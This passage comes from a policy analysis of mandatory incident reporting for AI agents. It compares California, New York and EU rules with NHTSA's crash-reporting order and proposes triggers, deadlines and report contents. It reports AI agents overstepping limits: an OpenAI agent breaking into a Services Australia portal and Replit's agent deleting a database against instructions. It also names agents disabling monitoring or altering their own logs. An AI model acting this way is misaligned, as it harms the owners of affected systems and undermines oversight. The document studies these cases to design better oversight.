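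This trigger is much broader than California's, but it covers few agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or helps keep such a product safe, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent normally meets neither condition, but if a company sells the same model as a tool for marking exams, that tool may well be high-risk.

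The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). The postponed chapter includes the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to before those dates.

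Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the leading companies' most capable models. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows companies how to comply, although news reports, including Nolan's, attribute the two-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55. OpenAI has signed the Code. Its Commitment 9 gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then update the report while the incident remains unresolved and file a final one within 60 days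 of resolving it.

The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki. This is the clearest sign so far that a legal duty has led a company to report an agent incident, though OpenAI may have sent the report without believing it had to. TNW pointed out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it was on time or whether it came before the Reuters story.

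### The duties side by side

The state laws and Article 55 require whoever trained the model to report incidents. Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems also require the deployer to report, and those rules are not yet fully in effect.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident: mainly death, injury or catastrophic risk | Close to California's | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
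| **Who reports** | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Provider; deployers must also inform the provider and authorities | Provider of the model |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
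| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | State oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority where the incident happened; AI Office for some systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Publication** | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the oversight office | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish |
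| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Set by national law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

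### Would OpenAI have had to report the Medicare breach?

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The agent plainly acted outside OpenAI's control for a time, but nobody died or was injured. Nothing in the published account suggests that it deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, 15 days after the last date on which it could have discovered the breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after that deadline.

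The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition would probably have led to the same answer. If the breach had counted and OpenAI had determined that by 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August.

Article 73 does not apply to the incident. OpenAI was using the agent internally for research, which is not one of the listed high-risk uses, and the incident happened in Australia, where there is no EU authority to receive a report.

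The strongest argument that OpenAI had a duty to report rests on Article 55. The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, and an agent that breaks into a government system has caused a breach in the ordinary sense. The breach may not count as serious, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal data. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an internal agent that lacked the released models' safeguards, or harm done entirely outside the EU. If all of these points went against OpenAI, it would have had to report by 17 August, or by 27 August if the 15-day limit applied.

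Even that report would have gone to Brussels. None of these laws entitles the owner of the affected system to hear about the incident from the developer, yet Services Australia most needed to know, because its portal still had the vulnerability. A reporting rule for agents, unlike one for car crashes, therefore has to provide for telling the victim as well as the regulator. OpenAI eventually told Services Australia at a time of its own choosing, though none of these laws clearly required it to.

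SB 53 would not cover either of the data deletions unless the loss led to something far worse, and the law is not aimed at developers like Replit, which builds its agent on other companies' models. A destroyed database might count as serious harm to property under the EU's definition, but a coding agent is unlikely to be classed as high-risk. That leaves Article 55, which would require the model's provider to find out what had happened inside another company.

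### What governments propose to add

Australia has gone furthest towards filling the gap. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. That would cover the Medicare breach without any need to show injury or catastrophe. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though this created no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also said it would make reporting compulsory and set up a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It plans legislation for 2027. The difficult part will be defining "misaligned behaviour", since a broad definition would include every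 citation an agent invents.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that by September 2026 the US Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. The White House had shown companies its own framework, which contained no process for public incident reporting.

A federal law could supplement companies' reports by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an incident before the company decides whether to disclose it. It could also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give an organisation like Services Australia its own claim against the developer.

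According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI proposed its own federal framework that would build on state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and would cover developers that no state law covers. But if it kept California's definition of an incident, companies would probably still not have to report a repeat of the Medicare breach.

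## Deciding which events must be reported, by whom and how fast

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI often leave a company to judge whether an event raised the risk of a catastrophe, and so whether it must be reported. NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes of automated vehicles requires far less judgement. If an air bag inflates in a crash while the automated system is driving, the company must report the crash, whoever caused it. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021, has amended it three times, and has published its reasons and an estimate of the cost. People drafting a similar duty for AI agents can borrow much from the order, but they need a different trigger because this one depends on a collision.

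### Why NHTSA wanted a new kind of report

Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning reports" on deaths, injuries and other signs of trouble. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why these were inadequate for automated driving. The reports arrive quarterly and don't identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 system. They include a fatal crash only if somebody has already claimed or alleged a defect. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and companies that only operate vehicles don't have to report anything. A firm running robotaxis built by another company could therefore have had a fatal crash without having to send NHTSA an early warning report.

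NHTSA filled the gap without writing a regulation. The Safety Act lets it order "any person" to file reports, and NHTSA used that power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), 108 companies received the order, and their duty to report began ten days later. This approach was fast, but the order expires after three years unless NHTSA renews it. NHTSA now plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

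### What the order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, suppliers of automation hardware and software, and operators of ADS vehicles. The list makes clear who must report, but a new company has no duty until NHTSA serves it with the order. The order also covers prototypes, so a company can't avoid reporting by calling a vehicle experimental.

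A crash is any physical impact with a road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle counts as involved even if it touches nothing, for example when its sudden braking allegedly made one car hit another.

The system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. The rule therefore covers crashes in which the driver had just taken over or wrongly believed the system was driving.

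The deadline runs from "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a lawsuit or a signal from the vehicle. The company has notice even if it has not verified the allegation. It then has five calendar days to report a crash in which:

- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user";
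- an air bag inflated in any of the vehicles;
- any of the vehicles needed towing, if the automated vehicle had an ADS.

Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month if expected property damage exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. These criteria exclude many minor crashes in which another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi. Less serious Level 2 crashes don't have to be reported.

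After a five-day report, the company must file an update by the 15th of the next month if it learns something materially new about any of nine items, such as the damage or whether the system was engaged. According to NHTSA's page about the order, it doesn't have to look for more facts. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, but companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can be fined up to $139 million for a related series of violations.

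### From one day to five

The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The other two relaxed the order considerably.

| | June 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death or hospital treatment** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| **Vulnerable road user** | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
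| **Only an air bag or a tow-away** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days, but a tow-away no longer counts for Level 2 |
| **Other ADS crashes** | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the damage conditions |
| **Several companies with the same crash** | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| **Nothing to report** | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No report |

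The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), objected to the one-day deadline within months and proposed a single report after five days. NHTSA accepted this proposal for the mildest of the urgent crashes in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) reported that the industry had sought this change, and another firm, Buchalter (2023), noted that NHTSA rejected the other comments it received.

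Two years later, NHTSA extended the five-day deadline to fatal crashes as well. Its supporting statements explained that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA's follow-up often began several days after the report. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly as soon as they learned of an especially notable crash. Commenters added that rushing made reports less accurate. NHTSA concluded that a five-day deadline would preserve the reports' value for investigations.

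These reasons are persuasive for cars, though two depend on circumstances. If NHTSA had more staff, it might have used the extra four days. The informal calls are voluntary, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to make one. NHTSA also doesn't say whether companies would have called as promptly if a formal report hadn't been due the next day.

NHTSA stopped requiring duplicate reports because they had "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion when staff did not realise that two reports described one crash. For example, a software supplier and the operator of its test fleet had both reported the same event. The new rule saves work, but it removes a chance to compare two accounts. A company must still report if it has materially different information, but it may find that hard to judge without seeing the other company's full report.

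### What it costs, and who objects

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice published in May, estimates the yearly burden. The order then named 106 companies. NHTSA expects them and a few newcomers to file 9,574 reports a year:

| | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| **Level 2, within five days** | 3,704 |
| **Level 2, updates** | 333 |
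| **ADS, within five days** | 2,810 |
| **ADS, updates** | 112 |
| **ADS, monthly** | 2,615 |

NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. The total is 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. NHTSA puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 a report, which is very little for an industry of this size.

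The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) replied that NHTSA was counting the wrong thing, because a carmaker must examine every crash it hears about to find the few it has to report. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules. Many had nothing to do with driver assistance, but carmakers would still have to check each one. If each check took half an hour (an invented figure), the checks would add 9,000 hours, increasing NHTSA's total by almost half. The alliance is right that the estimate should include screening, though even twice NHTSA's total would be a modest burden.

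The alliance also asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, since they are now available in roughly half of new vehicles, and to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds to match European practice. It wanted the reporting deadline to be five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused all three requests. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, that 30 seconds allowed for the handover between system and driver, and that companies could file early if a deadline fell on a weekend.

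The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) thought the order was too weak. A carmaker that doesn't collect crash data from its vehicles may never have notice of a crash, even if it collects other data from them to improve its product. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post. Consumer Reports proposed requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to identify and report crashes. It also objected to companies redacting crash narratives.

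NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it includes information from any source, not only data sent by the vehicle. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company can still arrange to receive very little information. On the narratives, NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential information and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

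### What a crash trigger misses

NHTSA wrote in its 2021 order that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". But the order requires a report only after an impact, so Waymo did not have to report that its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. The 2025 version omits the passage about not waiting but still says that NHTSA may investigate incidents without a crash.

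In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses to the events that must be reported. It declined because of the extra burden and because it wanted to focus on the kinds of report its investigators had found most useful. It added that it also learns of problems from consumer complaints and the media. This is a tolerable answer for cars, since many people can see what happens on public streets and some of them have cameras. Few outsiders can watch an AI agent at work, so a reporting duty for agents has to cover much more of what happens before anybody is hurt.

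### Choosing a trigger for agents

Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to defend, and most existing laws on AI incidents rely on it. Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks on agents, criticise it because an attacker can take over an agent without causing any harm that the law recognises. The same objection applies when the agent itself misbehaves. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records and copies nothing does that hospital little harm, but it may do more at the next one.

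A trigger based on any breach of the rules would produce too many reports. Agents try things that don't work, including opening files they have no permission to read, and most of these attempts are trivial. Near misses are also hard to use as a trigger, because people can disagree about how close an event came to causing harm.

The air bag suggests a way out. It inflates only in fairly serious crashes, and nobody has to judge how serious the crash was. An agent's duty could use events that play the same role. Besides death and injury, a company would report within five days if an agent, without authorisation:

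- entered another party's account or system;
- deleted or altered live data, or interrupted a running service;
- spent or transferred money;
- sent confidential data to someone not entitled to it;
- disabled its monitoring or altered its own log.

This list would cover OpenAI's Medicare breach and the deletion of the database on Replit. It would not clearly cover the agents that swapped tips on a German wiki, because anyone could edit it. A regulator would therefore still need other sources of information.

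The phrase "without authorisation" is the weak point of the reporting duty. Replit's agent had the technical ability to delete the database, but its user had told it to change nothing. A duty based only on technical permissions would miss that case, while one that also covered instructions would let companies argue about what the user meant. Following NHTSA's treatment of allegations, a company should have to report a customer's complaint that an agent acted without authority before contesting it.

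Blocked attempts could go into a monthly count. Near misses are easier to count for agents than for cars, because a tool that blocks a request can log it automatically. A sudden rise in the count after a new release would be worth an inquiry even if every attempt had failed.

### How much the trigger changes the volume

Suppose one developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks a month. In one task in 1,000, the agent tries to do something it has no permission to do, and controls stop 99 of 100 attempts. Of the attempts that succeed, one in 50 is serious enough for the five-day list above. Nobody is hurt. The figure of two hours per report comes from NHTSA, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

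| Trigger | Reports a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Any attempt to exceed permissions** | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| **Any successful attempt** | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **An event on the five-day list** | 20 | 40 |
| **Death or injury** | 0 | 0 |

With the loosest trigger, this one developer would spend 2.4 million hours a year on reports, about 125 times NHTSA's estimate for all the car companies together. Software could prepare most of the reports, but the regulator would then have to read 100,000 of them a month or have software read them. The tightest trigger takes no time and gives the regulator no information. The five-day list produces 20 reports a month, which a small office could read, and the monthly count still records that the other 99,980 attempts took place.

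The totals also depend on what counts as one event. If the same agent version deletes data for 300 customers in a week, the developer could reasonably file one report with a list of customers. The developer should group events by facts anyone can check, such as the software version, the tool and the action. Grouping them by suspected cause would let the developer decide the cause before an investigator had seen the evidence, and two different faults can look alike from outside.

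### What replaces "engaged"

A thirty-second window is long enough for a car because driving errors usually have effects almost at once. An agent may write a program on Monday that deletes a customer's files on Friday, after the agent has stopped running. Another agent may read a malicious instruction, store it in memory and act on it months later. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out before anyone recognises a gradually prepared attack. They leave open how much activity before and after an incident a company should record.

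A time limit for agents would therefore have to be much longer, and it should cover the agent's output as well as its actions. One possible rule would count an agent as engaged if, in the 90 days before the event, it acted on the affected system or produced code or instructions that ran there. The 90-day figure is a guess that a regulator would need to revise with experience. The rule would include some events that the agent did not cause, as NHTSA's rule does for cars, but this is acceptable in a first report because establishing the cause is the investigator's job.

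An incident should still have to be reported if a human approved the agent's action. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy that an agent's designers allow from the autonomy it actually exercises during an incident. At one end of their range, an agent writes code that exposes private data and a person approves it. That person may have read all of the code or none of it. If approval ended the duty to report, a company could avoid most reports by adding an approval step. NHTSA likewise requires reports of Level 2 crashes, even though a human is supposed to be supervising throughout.

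As NHTSA's order covers prototypes, the duty should also cover agents still in training or testing, the source of most of OpenAI's published cases.

### Who reports, and when the clock starts

A list of named companies would work for the developers of the leading models, because there are few of them, but not for deployers. Any shop that gives an agent access to its order database is a deployer, and no regulator could serve an order on all such businesses.

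Developers can't be the only ones to report incidents, because they won't see all of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one agent passing harmful code or instructions to another. The company running the first agent would not see what happened to the second. When an agent runs entirely on its user's computer, no intermediary company can monitor it.

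A workable rule would require reports from developers, deployers above a certain size, and deployers in sensitive sectors such as health care and banking. Other deployers would only have to tell the developer or supplier, whose own deadline would then start. When a developer and a deployer both have a duty to report, both should file. NHTSA found duplicate reports useless mainly because two companies were describing the same crash with much the same information. Reports on an agent incident would overlap less, because the developer knows which model version was running and what changed in it, while the deployer knows what the agent destroyed and who had given it access. The first to file would pass a shared incident number to the other, which should prevent most of the confusion NHTSA experienced.

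Five days is a sensible deadline for reporting to the regulator, unless the regulator has staff who would act sooner. The company needs to tell the affected party much faster, probably within 24 hours of having notice, because that party's system may still be vulnerable, as Services Australia's was. The company should stop any automatic deletion of logs as soon as it has notice.

Notice is harder to define for agents because many developers use software to monitor them. If every automated alert counted as notice, a careful developer would face thousands of new reporting deadlines a day and might monitor less. But a company could delay reporting by leaving alerts unread if only those confirmed by an employee counted. A compromise is to start the reporting period when a person confirms the alert or after seven days, whichever comes first, unless someone has reviewed the alert and recorded why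 it was false.

Even this does nothing about a company that doesn't monitor. Consumer Reports' proposal fits agents better than cars, because a developer that hosts an agent often already has its logs. That developer should have to search the logs for the events on the five-day list. A duty to search might have revealed the Medicare breach sooner. If a customer has arranged for the developer to store nothing, the duty would have to pass to the customer.

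### What a report must contain

Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 elements for describing an agent in a report. The first group covers what the agent did: its messages, its written reasoning, the data it read and changed, where outside data came from, and its autonomy. The second covers its powers, including the tools it could use and those it did, its effects on the operating system, the identity it acted under, and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task. The last group applies to systems of several agents and includes their messages to one another.

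Several elements of a report come in pairs, one describing the agent's design and the other the event. For example, a report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with the exact inputs and responses. This pairing is the most useful idea in the scheme because it helps investigators decide where to look first. If the agent used a tool that its design did not include, they can start there. Otherwise, they can turn to its instructions or data.

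The scheme is preliminary. It rests on expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory. It focuses on attacks, though they suggest that the description of the agent could also be used for incidents that involve no attack. Requiring every element in a five-day report would be a mistake. A full message history may contain private data about people unconnected to the incident, and authentication tokens, which are also among the 17, can work like passwords. A report should identify the tokens an agent used without reproducing them.

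NHTSA's form collects just enough information to show which crashes deserve follow-up. A first report on an agent could do the same with these items:

- the event on the list that triggered the report, and when and how the company learned of it;
- the developer, the deployer, and the versions of the model and the surrounding software;
- the task, the tools used and the permissions in force;
- whether a person approved the action;
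- who was affected, whether they know, and whether the harm is continuing;
- a short narrative;
- where the full logs are and how long the company will keep them.

The company would preserve the rest of the 17 elements for investigators, in a form that reveals tampering. As under NHTSA's current rule, it would send updates only when it learned something new. The exception is that a company still investigating should report its progress every month.

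People will disagree about whether reports should include a narrative. Pustozerova and colleagues would replace free text in standardised reports with broad categories to protect privacy. Consumer Reports values crash narratives because they let researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. Both concerns are reasonable, and a regulator can largely address both by requiring a narrative, publishing it by default and removing only personal data and specific technical secrets. Categories alone would record agent incidents poorly, because nobody yet knows which categories will matter.

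### Whether agents may file reports themselves

An agent may be the only witness to what another agent did. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could collect information about such incidents and file reports, which would be especially valuable when the other agent runs on a private computer that no company monitors. They also warn that agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, which an attacker could use to distract a regulator from a real incident. Tying each reporting agent to an identified person or company might reduce this risk.

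An agent's account of its own conduct deserves suspicion. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what happened. An attacker could also make an agent that prepares reports disclose confidential information in them. The software around the agent should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

Under NHTSA's order, a signal from a vehicle can give the manufacturer notice of a crash, but the manufacturer must file the report and faces the penalty if it is false. Similarly, an alert from a company's own agent could start the reporting period, with a named employee responsible for what the company then sends. Reports from outside agents could go into a separate queue. The regulator would treat them much as NHTSA treats public complaints, as leads that create no duty for anyone until a person has looked at them.

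## Checking the reports and turning them into rates

Companies sent NHTSA 3,773 reports of ADS crashes between mid-2021 and August 2026, but these describe about 2,450 separate crashes on public roads. Some reports came months late, and in one case a company omitted the most serious part of what its car did. Even an accurate count can't show how safe a system is, because the Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. A regulator that collects reports on AI agents will have to do the same checking, but there is no agreed equivalent of miles driven for turning its counts into rates.

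### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 ODI opened an audit query, AQ25002, because Tesla had filed reports "several months or more" after the crashes they described. Tesla blamed its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal.

In October, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a letter demanding information on more than 120 reports, including the date Tesla first had notice of each crash. The reporting deadline runs from that date. NHTSA understood that some of Tesla's data had not been feeding into its reporting, and that Tesla had later searched the backlog. The order counts a signal from the vehicle as notice, so Tesla's case would look weak if it argued that nobody at the company knew of a crash while the data sat unread. But the letter doesn't establish that Tesla broke the order.

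Tesla had also stated in each report how it learned of the crash. The sources it named included an engineering review, a data privacy request and the NTSB, so federal investigators apparently knew about at least one crash before Tesla's reporting staff did.

NHTSA can spot a late report by comparing two dates on the form, but it needs other sources to find crashes that were never reported. In the same letter, NHTSA cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported it. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. That may be right, but a company has to report a qualifying crash whoever caused it. A regulator for agents could make both checks with little effort, by comparing dates automatically and by searching complaints, lawsuits and the news for unreported incidents.

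### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, reported promptly but incompletely. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

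In a consent order in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to accept closer supervision. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and the crash itself harmed Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month as the crash, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names the crash as one of two that shut down entire programmes.

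Cruise also recalled its software to correct how its cars behaved after a collision, so the detail it had left out was the defect itself. A form that covers only the impact can be completely accurate and still omit such a fault. An agent's worst behavior may also come after the event that triggers the report. For example, it might delete a database and then fill it with invented records. A report on an agent should therefore cover everything the agent did until somebody stopped it.

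### What companies black out

A company that wants to keep information confidential has to send NHTSA the full text with the sensitive passages in brackets, a redacted version for the public, its reasons for the request and a certificate. NHTSA's chief counsel then decides whether the claim is justified. The agency's own investigators can read everything, so redaction mainly affects outsiders who might otherwise notice a pattern.

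Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives they read contained redactions, and that companies had blacked out some of them completely. The researchers want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted details of its crashes, and asked NHTSA why it allowed this. The two accounts are compatible if other companies remove a few words and Tesla removes most of the text. Teoh and colleagues also studied robotaxis, while the senators were writing about Tesla's Level 2 system.

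The senators inferred that NHTSA has the power to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims and doesn't use it. They may be right, but they did not show how NHTSA's lawyers had assessed any particular claim. A regime for AI agents could avoid this uncertainty by requiring each decision to be published with a sentence of reasons. It could also automatically reject any claim the company doesn't justify within a month, which would put the burden on the company.

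### From filings to crashes

Researchers who want to use NHTSA's data have to clean it themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, set out each step:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **All ADS filings** | | 3,773 |
| **Keep only the latest version of each report** | 437 | 3,336 |
| **Keep reports in which the company had verified that the ADS was engaged** | 83 | 3,253 |
| **Drop crashes in parking lots** | 222 | 3,031 |
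| **Merge reports of the same crash** | 363 | 2,668 |
| **Drop events that the narrative rules out** | 218 | 2,450 |

Most of the duplicates arose because two companies reported the same crash. General Motors and Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers, both reported crashes during supervised driving. NHTSA's data has a field that links reports of the same incident. Teoh and colleagues believed that it linked reports only within a single company, but Jang found that it had already joined 288 groups of reports from these two pairs of companies, leaving only five pairs of duplicates to find by reading the reports. A regulator could prevent such confusion by documenting its data fields.

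The last step removed 174 reports whose narratives showed that the ADS was not driving at impact, 38 that did not describe a crash, and 11 about crashes on private property. A few reports fell into more than one of these groups. The order's 30-second window probably explains many of the 174.

Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the narratives, then compared its answers with the fields that companies had filled in separately. The model correctly identified whether a crash was on a public road 99.6% of the time, but the type of crash only 74% of the time. Its answers also tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had run into the other one. The model classified only seven of them that way, although it was instructed to go by the contact and ignore fault.

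Narratives also omit facts. In 20 of 112 crashes where an air bag inflated, the narrative omitted this. Regulators will probably need AI to read agent reports in bulk, so they should ask for the important facts in separate fields and use the narratives to understand those facts.

### Three traps in the crash data

Companies record driverless operation in different ways. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the crashes from 2021 to 2024 for "None" returns 456 results, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding the remote category brings in 120 more crashes, all from other companies. However, the field doesn't distinguish people who steer the car remotely from people who only give it advice.

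Whether a car was towed is a poor guide to how serious a robotaxi crash was. A robotaxi company will tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the crash damaged only a sensor. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the difference, because the ADS vehicle is usually stationary and hit by the other one. If a crash counts as serious when either vehicle is towed, an air bag deploys, or someone has an injury beyond a complaint of pain, then 43% of the 2,450 crashes are serious. The share falls to 16% if tows of the ADS vehicle don't count. Reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers under the first definition, but driverless cars have no serious reversing crashes under the second.

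Empty cars also make robotaxi crashes look less dangerous than they are. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from cars on their way to a pickup.

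Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that there is still a real benefit when an empty car crashes without hurting anyone. They add that this benefit shrinks, or even reverses, if robotaxis put more traffic on the road. This is a serious possibility, since Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

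All three have close equivalents in AI agents. Developers may use "autonomous" to describe agents with different degrees of supervision. A cautious company may suspend an agent after any odd behaviour, so counting suspensions as serious incidents would make that company look worse than a careless one. An agent working on test data can't harm anyone, so a developer could lower the reported rate of harm by including test runs in the total.

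### Working out a rate

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, such as miles driven. A count alone can make a growing fleet look as if it is becoming more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crashes per mile fell.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counted 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. Jang estimated that the cars had driven 116 million miles, which gives 5.6 crashes per million miles. The estimated rate was 10.2 in Austin and 2.9 in Phoenix, so Austin looked 3.5 times as dangerous as Phoenix.

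Much of this difference comes from how Jang divided the miles. Each city received the share that it had of all the driverless miles Waymo had ever driven up to December 2025. Waymo has served Phoenix since 2020, so Phoenix has a large store of old miles, and Austin, a new city, has few. But Austin's share of recent driving was much larger. Its total rose from 3.2 million miles by June 2025, as EVMagz reported, to 21.1 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. Austin therefore had 10.7% of the four cities' miles in that year, not the 6.3% that Jang assumed, and Phoenix had 27.4% instead of 40.2%. Dividing the same 116 million miles by the past year's shares gives different rates:

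| City | Crashes | Million miles, by all-time share | Crashes per million | Million miles, by past year's share | Crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco** | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| **Los Angeles** | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 35.2 | 5.3 |
| **Phoenix** | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 31.8 | 4.2 |
| **Austin** | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |

Austin's rate is now about 1.4 times Phoenix's, and San Francisco has the highest. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. Austin's crashes seem milder. Waymo calculates that 51% of its reported crashes there changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, compared with 42% in Phoenix.

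The total of 116 million miles is probably also too low. Waymo had driven 96 million miles by the end of June 2025 and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. Jang left out Atlanta, but even after subtracting all the miles Waymo had driven there, the increase is at least 115 million miles in nine months, and Jang's crashes cover a longer period. At 130 million miles, the top of Jang's range, the rate would be 5.0.

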